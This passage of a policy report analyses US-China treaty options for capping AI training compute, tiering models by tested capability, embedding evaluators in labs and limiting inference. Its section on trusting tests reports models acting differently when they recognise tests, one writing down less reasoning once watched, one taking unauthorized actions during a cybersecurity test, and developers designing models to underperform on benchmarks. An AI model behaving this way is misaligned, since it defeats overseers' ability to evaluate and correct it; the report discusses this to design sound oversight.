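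Combining Aguirre's counting method with MIRI's ceiling would rule out models trained on the outputs of today's large models, closing a serious loophole in a low cap. But the combined rule would be hard to apply, because AI models have written a good deal of the text on the web, and a developer who collects that text usually can't tell which model wrote which page.

The two approaches also treat failed experiments differently. Aguirre does not count trial models that people have looked at and discarded. This is convenient for developers, but they still use what they learn from discarded trials to build the next model. As worded, the exemption also depends on human judgment, so it would no longer apply once AI systems choose which trials to keep.

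A training cap needs to count repeated fine-tuning as a running total. MIRI's draft applies its limit for existing models to each run, so a series of runs that each stay below 10^23 could add up to far more. Aguirre's rule avoids this by adding the compute used in each round of fine-tuning to that of all earlier training. A running total is also needed when a developer splits one run into parts, which *Toward a Global Regime* acknowledges as a weakness of limits on individual chips. That paper describes a possible solution in which a secure processor next to each chip attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers with which training began, would give the model's total compute regardless of how many parts the training was split into. Such hardware needs several more years of research.

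### How a fixed cap wears out

How long a fixed cap stays useful depends on how fast training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the agreement begins would take about 3.7 × 10^22 three years later. Sixteen H100s, the most that their draft leaves unmonitored, would need five years for the original training run and 67 days for the later one (own arithmetic).

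Several sources support a rate of about threefold per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an Epoch AI estimate that the required computation halves every eight months, a study that found a threefold improvement per year, and a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. But the estimate MIRI's draft relies on covers only pretraining and uses data that end in 2023.

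*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and finds a much faster fall. It divides an index that averages ten common tests into levels, then measures how quickly the minimum training computation used to reach each level fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training computation.

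The results for individual levels ranged from a twofold fall to a nearly 30,000-fold fall, and Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized the method for being this noisy. Shah added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, and that many do extra computation while answering, which training FLOP doesn't include. Shah still agreed that three is too low for this kind of progress, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year. The author's best guess, after allowing for other evidence, was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise concludes that the required computation falls severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that dubious statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

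The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to how long a cap is useful (own arithmetic).

| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | What a 10^24 capability takes after one year | Time until it takes only 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^22 | 1.7 years |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10^22 | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

MIRI's own number is out of date for the same reason, since its draft dates from November 2025. To get the same safety margin today, negotiators would have to start at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP if the rate is threefold, or 5 × 10^22 if it is 20-fold.

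The fast estimates measure catch-up, meaning how little computing power developers need to repeat something a larger model has already done. Developers who are catching up can use the larger model for distillation and synthetic data, and they already know the result is possible. A developer trying to go beyond every existing model has no stronger model to learn from, so a cap meant to keep anyone from surpassing today's best models may lose its effect more slowly than the table's lower rows suggest. The fast rates are the relevant ones for a cap meant to keep today's abilities from spreading widely.

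Another finding suggests that the cap would erode more slowly. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes experiments by MIT FutureTech, a research group, which found that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. Such methods would help less at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^26, so a low cap would slow some of the progress that erodes it. The experiments concern pretraining, so they give little reason to expect slower erosion from distillation or reinforcement learning.

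Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the threefold rate. After a second jump of that size, a capability that had taken 10^24 operations to train would take 1.4 × 10^23 as soon as developers adopted the new method (own arithmetic). Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about steady improvement, because a steady trend gives warning. They expect large gains to remain possible, since people learn from far less data than AI models do. Approaches to AI other than today's neural networks might also need much less computation.

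Automated AI research could speed up algorithmic progress. A training cap would not limit this research, because it uses compute to run AI systems, not to train them. If these systems doubled the pace of progress, the compute needed to train a given capability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold. A capability that took 10^24 FLOP would then need only 10^22 FLOP after 2.1 years instead of 4.2 (own arithmetic).

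### Lowering the cap

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. Aguirre would let an international agency do this, and also raise the cap if developers could prove that larger systems were safe. *Toward a Global Regime* suggests an expert panel that meets regularly and can act quickly, much as the European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament. The panel would lower the cap whenever a model reached a given score on broad capability tests with less computation than any earlier model, and would leave a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

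The parties could instead write a schedule into the treaty, for example a cut to one third every year. This would let companies plan ahead and spare the two governments from renegotiating each step. But a schedule relies on a guess about how fast the FLOP needed for a given capability will fall, and errors in that guess compound. If the cap falls threefold a year while the FLOP needed fall 20-fold, the cap is about 7 times too loose after one year and 44 times too loose after two. If the two rates are reversed, the cap is too strict by the same factors and bans harmless models (own arithmetic). A panel that follows the evidence avoids most of this error, though it learns about an improvement only after somebody has used it to train a better model. The sensible compromise is a modest automatic cut every year, with a panel that can order larger ones.

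A higher starting point would leave more room for cuts. A cap that starts at 10^27 FLOP and falls threefold a year to keep pace with progress would take 6.3 years to reach 10^24, while one that falls 20-fold a year would take 2.3 years (own arithmetic). However, the parties would begin by allowing much larger runs, close to or above the size of today's largest.

The cap can't be lowered forever. Each cut makes a violation possible with fewer chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as that number shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Faster chips also let a smaller cluster perform the same number of FLOP. The computation needed for image recognition has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, and Aguirre says that a limit on computation would not stay useful for very long if the most capable AI systems followed the same trend. If the cap kept falling, authorities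 would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt they could do and think would be wrong in any case.

### Restricting research

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. Their draft covers four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways of training large models outside monitored data centers
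- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which is prohibited. Governments would also have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted.

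There are precedents for restricting dangerous knowledge. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private person comes up with it. A 1951 law lets US agencies bar inventors from publishing or even using some inventions. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain genetic experiments. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted AI research, so a ban would directly affect few careers, though inspectors would still need a way to check compliance.

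The nuclear precedent is weaker than it appears. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. Nuclear secrets are also of limited use without uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone with enough chips can use an AI method. Cryptography may be a closer comparison, since it is also just knowledge. The United States restricted its export as a military technology until 1996 but failed to contain the RSA algorithm.

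The boundary of a ban would be hard to draw. A better method for training medical models may also work for general ones, and officials would have to judge whether a gain was "significant" before anyone had measured it. Scher and colleagues concede that even their definition of AI may be too broad, and say it should not cover programs such as spellcheckers. Researchers who feared punishment would probably give up permitted work close to the boundary, including some safety research, which often involves new ways of training.

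It is also unclear how much a ban on algorithm research would achieve, and Koopmanschap and Barten list this as a question for future research. According to Epoch AI, most of the improvement may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, the ban would miss the main source of progress. MIRI's draft also regulates data selection and data generation, but preparing data is such ordinary work that policing it would reach much further into the industry.

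A ban would also make verification harder. While researchers publish, both governments can see how fast methods improve and lower the cap to match. Under a ban, rule-breakers would know the true rate of improvement best. Plan A's public research would avoid this problem but would also spread each improvement to everyone, including anyone with hidden chips.

Automating research weakens the ban further. Governments could conceivably limit the work of some tens of thousands of people, but once AI systems can do the same research, governments must also control what those systems work on. MIRI acknowledges that this would be harder to verify if many people had such systems.

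How much these objections matter depends on how long the agreement has to last. For a deal of two or three years, cuts to the cap could probably keep up with progress at the threefold rate, and the harm done by a research ban would be hard to justify. At the 20-fold rate, cuts alone would struggle to keep up within two years. Cuts alone can't sustain a halt of several decades at either rate, so anyone who wants one has to defend restrictions on research or expect the cap to fail.

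MIRI's list of approved training methods could serve as a weaker substitute for a research ban. Researchers could study and publish new methods, but nobody could use one in a run above 10^22 FLOP until it was on the list. This would protect far more freedom than a ban and still slow the use of breakthroughs in large models. It would not restrict runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval. MIRI admits that even its full plan, which includes the research ban, bets that no illicit discovery will make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence. With the list alone, such a discovery could be made and published legally.

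## Adding tiers based on what models can do

However often the parties lower a training cap, the number of operations used in training will be a poor measure of how dangerous some models are. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to distill a large model into a smaller one. The small model falls below a cap of 10^24 FLOP, yet it may be able to break into computer networks. A model that only forecasts the weather may be harmless even if its training takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 30 times the cap. To correct such errors, some designers would add capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do in tests, and sort models into tiers with different duties.

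### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that risk depends partly on circumstances outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions can respond. They argue that a FLOP count should mainly trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, because training compute is a crude proxy for risk. More burdensome duties should depend on the test results.

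They still put compute first because a filter has to work early and take little effort. The company that rents out the chips can confirm a developer's FLOP count without seeing the model's design or data, whereas capability tests require skilled staff and often access to company secrets. A FLOP threshold spares most developers those tests. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it studies the ecological risk in depth.

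Under a US-China agreement, the developer would declare a training run in advance. If the planned computing power exceeded the monitored threshold, evaluators would test the model and place it in a tier that set the developer's duties. An untested model could start in the middle tier. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions if the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. The tiers might look like the following, which is this report's own illustration and not a published proposal.

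| Tier | What the tests find | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No serious help with weapons or hacking, little ability to do AI research | Registration, new tests after major changes |
| Middle | A dangerous ability that known safeguards can contain | Protection of the model against theft, monitoring of its use, evaluators inside the laboratory |
| High | The ability to cause a catastrophe or to automate most AI research | No further training or use until safeguards catch up |

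Aguirre sets a system's tier by how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that is strong in two of them must have outside safety audits before release, and one that is strong in all three needs approval before training begins. Every system above Aguirre's compute ceiling is illegal. Because these tiers don't depend on a list of dangers, they could catch one that nobody thought to test for. But they could underrate a narrow system that designs toxins, because it is strong only in intelligence.

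Heim and Koessler wrote about domestic regulation, in which a high FLOP count leads to scrutiny rather than a ban. A treaty with a strict threshold bans any model that exceeds it, so its drafters have to decide whether capability tests can override the cap.

### Two models on the wrong side of the line

Whether anyone tests the distilled model depends on where the compute threshold is set. It took 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, 50 times MIRI's monitored threshold of 10^22, so evaluators would examine it under MIRI's draft. *A Narrow Path* starts licensing at 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the model's training compute, so nobody would examine it under that plan. The developer could also improve the model after pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, so the model could come to perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^24 to 10^25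 FLOP (own arithmetic).

A low filter catches such models but is expensive to run. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, so a run of 10^22 would cost about $7,000 (own arithmetic), probably much less than testing the resulting model thoroughly. It would help to add a second trigger, under which a distilled model could start in the same tier as the larger model it learned from and move down only if tests justified it. The EU's AI Act applies this idea more broadly by letting the European Commission classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its data or its number of users.

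The AI Act also exempts a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP from the extra duties if it can show that the model poses no systemic risk. This would be harder under a strict cap, which forbids the training needed to produce a model to test. Permission to train the weather model would therefore have to depend on its planned data, design and purpose. A model that takes in temperatures and air pressures and produces only forecasts is unlikely to have unexpected capabilities. Evaluators could check during training that the developer was building what it had declared, and test the finished model before anyone used it.

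Biology models should not be treated as leniently. President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, specialized biology tools take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models, and their abilities depend much more on the quality of the data. They are unsure that a compute threshold makes sense for such tools, partly because so many laboratories could cross it. The subject of the training data may be a better first trigger for these tools than the amount of training compute.

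### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Before the current debate, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause development if a model fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes up a related idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asks every frontier company to admit "embedded evaluators", outside specialists with roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

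Amodei's plan also includes checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned the plan into principles for US legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The law could also block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

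Anthropic has promised a weaker version of the waiting period. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company will try a 14-day wait and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable" and has not proposed a joint compute cap. The checkpoints could still work under such a cap, since they would help assess whether a model is dangerous, which a FLOP count alone can't show.

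The main reason to put evaluators inside the company is to let them test models earlier. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that tests models for hidden misbehavior, adds that some of the worst risks come from a developer's own use of a model before release. These risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

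Pausing training for tests lengthens short runs the most, relative to their length. If evaluators tested a model at 10^22 FLOP and again each time the total doubled, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need seven rounds. Training on 10,000 H100s would take about three days, and one-day tests would extend that to ten. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need ten rounds, which would extend it from 29 days to 39 (own arithmetic, at 40% utilization). Developers could keep training while evaluators tested a saved copy, but in the shorter run, the model would complete a third of its training during each one-day test.

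In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. That influence matters most for a treaty, because an evaluator who can only advise gives the other country no assurance. A move to a higher tier would therefore have to bring that tier's duties into force automatically.

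Anthropic has also suggested rules for choosing evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a company framework that would require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator. The framework would eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. A treaty would be safer with both kinds of threshold, because without a FLOP trigger, evaluators would have to rely on developers to tell them which models to test.

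### China's framework

China published its own list of frontier risks the same month as Amodei's first essay. On September 14, the government issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written by TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, as reported in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The preface describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of its development will exceed human foresight and control. Zhao notes that the framework also covers models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and that it calls for developers to validate safety during training. An appendix sets out principles for grading risks, so the idea of a tiered system would already be familiar in Beijing.

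The framework is guidance, however, and gives no outside evaluator a legal right to follow a training run. China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then inspect training data and algorithms, and some security assessments take place before launch. Zhao says that releasing a model's parameters for download may not clearly count as offering a service. The rules also seem not to cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, the use that worries Amodei most.

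Parts of China's approach may change, as it has begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. But it has not proposed independent monitors inside companies. It relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A joint system would therefore have to let each country use different kinds of evaluators or ask China to accept monitors inside companies, which it does not have.

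### Where to draw the lines

Capability tests are more precise than FLOP counts but much harder for a rival to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes this objection to Amodei's proposed international speed limit on AI self-improvement, which is modeled on the US-Soviet SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. The article also notes that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Negotiators who followed that example would make FLOP limits legally binding and use capability tiers to add further duties.

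The number of tiers matters because test results are noisy. Heim and Koessler note that slight changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answers considerably. If a test is scored from 0 to 100 and results vary by 5 points in either direction, dividing the scale into three equal tiers would leave about 20% of possible scores close enough to a boundary for chance to decide the tier. Ten tiers would raise that to 90% (own arithmetic). More tiers would also give two governments that distrust each other more boundaries to dispute.

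If there are few tiers, the duties jump sharply at each line, which gives developers a strong reason to stay just below it. This is tolerable for a FLOP threshold, because a developer who stops at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP has complied with a cap of 10^24 and has a slightly weaker model than a larger run with the same methods would have produced. A low test score is less reassuring, because Heim and Koessler warn that a company could design a model to do badly on a benchmark while keeping the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Three or four tiers, unannounced tests and evaluators the developer does not choose seem a reasonable compromise. Any score close to a line should put the model in the higher tier.

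### How far to trust the tests

Even an honest developer can get a misleading result, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. If such a model misbehaved in 2% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognized, testers would see a rate of 1% (this report's calculation). Doubling the measured rate would correct it only if the model was equally likely to recognize every kind of test. If it recognized tests for the most dangerous behavior most easily, the true rate could be much more than double the measured one.

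Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. When someone told Astra that a person was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. Rodriguez says that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the model had concluded it was in a simulation and kept believing this despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet. More realistic tests might be harder for models to recognize, but they are dangerous if the test environment is connected to the outside world.

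These findings most undermine tests of how a model tends to behave. Tests of what it can do are more reliable, because a working attack is proof that the model can write one. Failure to write one is much weaker evidence, since the model may have held back or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. A treaty should therefore let a single well-documented result move a model up a tier, but require much more evidence to move it down.

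Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests some of the evidence that might support moving a model to a lower tier. A developer should be able to show that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to during internal use, and that its reasoning would have revealed an attempt. The reasoning condition would be hard to meet for a model like Astra, which wrote down less of its reasoning once it knew that someone was reading. By this standard, the distilled model in the first example would probably remain under strict duties for a long time even if it passed every test. The weather model would be easier to move down because its safety depends mostly on a design that leaves it unable to act.

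### Whose results would count

Washington and Beijing would probably accept each other's FLOP counts more readily than each other's test results. Compute already plays some role in both countries' AI policy. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that used training compute as one criterion for identifying "critical AI". Inspectors can also check a FLOP count against the chips used and their running time, whereas a test score depends on the questions, the prompts and the tester's effort.

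The most important tests are also the hardest to share. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains hints about which steps are difficult. A rival would learn from a report on hacking ability what the other country's best model can attack. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned that advanced US models such as Mythos could pose serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, so Beijing would have a security interest in the results. Heim and Koessler add that published scores could expose a company's progress in algorithms and intensify competition. The two governments could exchange only the tier and keep the questions and scores secret, but then neither could tell whether the other had tested properly.

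The two countries would also start from unequal positions. Leading Chinese developers often release their models' parameters, so American testers can download and examine those models without asking, though they learn little this way about models still in training. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their parameters private. Chinese testers could use the public versions of the American models, which come with the companies' safeguards, but could not examine the underlying models in the same way. If the treaty required equal access, American companies would have to give up more than Chinese ones.

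A limited form of mutual acceptance still looks feasible. A government that reports a dangerous result for its own country's model takes on burdensome duties, so the other side has little reason to doubt the report. A favorable result deserves less trust because the reporting government benefits from it. The treaty could therefore accept unfavorable self-reports at once and recognize favorable ones only after a joint team had repeated the tests, perhaps in a secure room from which nobody could remove the questions.

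The two governments could begin with tests that reveal few secrets, such as checking whether a model escapes a standard locked environment or detects that it is being tested. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use the new bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Common test procedures would fit that agenda, and the two countries' experts seem to agree enough to start. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that they largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

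## Limiting the computing power that runs models

Training caps and capability tiers limit which models a developer may have, but not how much computing power the developer may use to run them. A company could run a legal, fully tested model on 100 chips or on a million, and the model could get far more done in a month on the million.

### Why a training cap may not be enough

A model can make up for less training by computing for longer when it runs, as in the hypothetical case from *Beyond Training*. A company can also run many copies at once and have them share what they find. Aguirre thinks superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and form groups larger and more effective than human ones.

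These effects matter most when the copies do AI research. OpenAI's researchers already rely on agents, and the value of their coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A training cap would not cover much of this work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projects that the leading company will devote 5 to 10% of its computing power to running AI researchers, 20% to generating training data and 35% to research experiments. Many of those experiments would be training runs far too small to reach a cap.

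MIRI's draft treaty nevertheless leaves inference largely unrestricted. A company could run existing models on any number of chips, provided they were in monitored facilities and inspectors could tell that nobody was using them for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues describe this as a compromise that lets people keep the benefits of today's models and avoids the more invasive checks that limits on inference would need.

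They concede that the compromise fails once a model can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research just by running. They already saw a warning sign in OpenAI's o-series models, which do better when they compute for longer before answering. Nobody has shown that a 2026 model could cause a catastrophe just by running. But with agent use at OpenAI growing this fast, models may soon automate much of AI research, so a treaty negotiated now should probably include some limit on inference.

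### A ceiling on speed

The most direct limit is a maximum speed, in FLOP/s, for a running AI system. Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, proposes a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s and reporting to a regulator from 10^18. Large clusters above 10^18 would also need regular permission to keep computing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* proposes thresholds ten times lower, with a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s and licenses required from 10^17.

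At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 10^20 FLOP/s is the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Chips that run a model usually spend even more of their time waiting for memory than chips that train one. At 10% utilization, the 100,000 chips would do 10^19 FLOP of useful work per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which gives

10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^7

or 50 million tokens a second. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can type, that is enough for a million agents. The table applies the same assumptions to the other limits (own arithmetic, with about one kilowatt per H100, including the rest of the server).

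| Limit | FLOP/s | H100s | Power | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's ceiling | 10^20 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 1,000,000 |
| *A Narrow Path*'s ceiling | 10^19 | 10,000 | 10 MW | 100,000 |
| Aguirre's reporting threshold | 10^18 | 1,000 | 1 MW | 10,000 |
| *A Narrow Path*'s licensing threshold | 10^17 | 100 | 100 kW | 1,000 |
| MIRI's largest unmonitored cluster | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 16 kW | 160 |

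These numbers are rough. A model with ten times as many active parameters would cut every figure in the last column to a tenth, and doubling the utilization would double each one. The chips could also run out of memory before they run out of computing power. Agents mostly reread text they have already processed, which takes little computation, but the chips must keep that text in memory. More than 85% of the agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, come from such stored text, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

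Even so, Aguirre's ceiling looks too high to prevent automated AI research. If each agent did a tenth of a human researcher's work, a million agents would equal 100,000 researchers. That is more people than Scher and colleagues think have the skills to do the research they want to restrict. The agents would also need chips for their experiments. *A Narrow Path*'s ceiling would allow the equivalent of 10,000 researchers (own arithmetic). Aguirre intends his ceiling as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and grants that unless a limit is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent human-level AI that could seriously disrupt society.

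### What counts as one system

How much the ceiling would affect ordinary users depends on whether it applies to a connected system, a site or a whole company. According to mithils3's *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, Google said in 2026 that it processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.2 billion a second. That is 24 times the 50 million in the example (own arithmetic), although Google's figure covers every product, and many of its tokens probably need less computation. Google might have to shut down most of its AI services if the ceiling applied to each company, but could spread them over a few dozen data centers if it applied to each site.

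Aguirre's *Compute accounting technical details* groups computation by how it is connected, not by which building it runs in. It takes all the computation that could have affected an output, counts only the part that is new since the previous output, and divides by the time between the two. A chatbot answering a million unrelated customers would then seem to count as a million small systems, so the ceiling would not affect the customers. A million agents that pass results to one another would count together. This matches the danger much better, but inspectors would have to know which agents exchange results, whereas for a site they could count the chips and multiply by the speed on the data sheet. Aguirre uses the cluster's total speed as an approximation when a single network runs at a steady rate, but for a busy chatbot the approximation and the definition could differ by a factor of a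 million.

FLOP/s is also an ambiguous unit unless the number format is specified. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A B200 is only two to three times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so the B200 figure presumably counts operations on much shorter numbers. MIRI's rule for converting between number formats would resolve this ambiguity.

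Chips could enforce part of a limit on computing speed themselves. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to others on an approved list, and chips that perform a licensed amount of computation and then stop until someone renews the license. The approved list would restrict training more than inference, because training a large model needs very fast links between chips, while agents can exchange text over slow ones.

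### How the ceilings compare with 2026 capacity

The largest data centers passed Aguirre's ceiling before it was published. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, a data center now owned by SpaceXAI, became the first site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. It had 200,000 by February 2025, a month before the current version of Aguirre's essay. The computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months.

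By September 2026 the largest operating AI data center was Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's ranking. The ranking gives power, so the number of chips has to be estimated. Epoch AI puts another large site, New Carlisle, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts. Colossus 2 would have about 600,000 H100-equivalents at that ratio, or about 950,000 at one kilowatt each. If the ceilings apply to individual sites, that is six to nine times Aguirre's ceiling and 60 to 95 times the one in *A Narrow Path* (own arithmetic).

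The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the AI chips sold worldwide so far exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents. If the total has since grown 2.6-fold, roughly its recent yearly rate, it is now near 40 million, enough for 400 systems at Aguirre's ceiling (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the underlying figures are estimates from financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage.

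A limit on the computing power at each site does not limit the total across all sites. This matters less for training, since splitting a large run across many sites is difficult and slow. But agents that work independently can run at separate sites, so ten sites with 10,000 chips each can run as many agents as one site with 100,000.

MIRI's limit on cluster size determines which chips must be monitored, rather than how large a facility can be. Any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility. Few private individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would have little effect on ordinary users. An unmonitored cluster could run only around 160 agents, though inspectors would struggle to find a cluster that small. Clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory must also be monitored. Scher and colleagues added the memory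 limit to prevent illicit training, but it also helps restrict inference, because it takes fewer of the newer chips, which have more memory, to reach it.

### Gigawatts of new data centers

The United States and China could agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centers each may build, instead of limiting individual systems. The investor Albert Wenger proposed this in 2026, in Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*. Other countries could join, and the treaty could let them build more to serve their own people. Wenger argues that AI systems that improve AI systems will need enormous additions of capacity, so even a crude limit would delay them considerably.

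The proposal gives no number for the limit. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing power to electricity, each gigawatt supports about 640,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 6.4 million agents under the assumptions above (own arithmetic). AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even if all construction stopped, the leading companies would still have enough chips to run many millions of agents.

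The limit's main advantage is that both governments could check most of it from space, since large data centers give off a lot of heat and need conspicuous power connections. Wenger compares the scheme to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states declare their nuclear sites, account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors, with chips taking the place of the material. Wenger says the nuclear regime has held for more than fifty years, but Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and that North Korea left it and did the same.

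Wenger suggests that countries declare sites of a gigawatt or more. That threshold is too high, because Colossus 2 would fall just below it if the treaty counted only the power for the computers, and companies could build any number of slightly smaller sites without declaring them. A threshold of 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100s, would cover far more sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites of that size if nobody is trying to hide them.

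*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by the campaign group ControlAI, objects to a related idea, a domestic ban on new data centers. It argues that a ban would not stop superintelligence, because companies want superintelligence and data centers are only a means to it. An agreement with China would remove the worry that a country that stops building will be left behind. The rest of the objection still applies, because a company that can't build could move its existing chips from serving customers to research, and the limit could then hurt the public more than the researchers.

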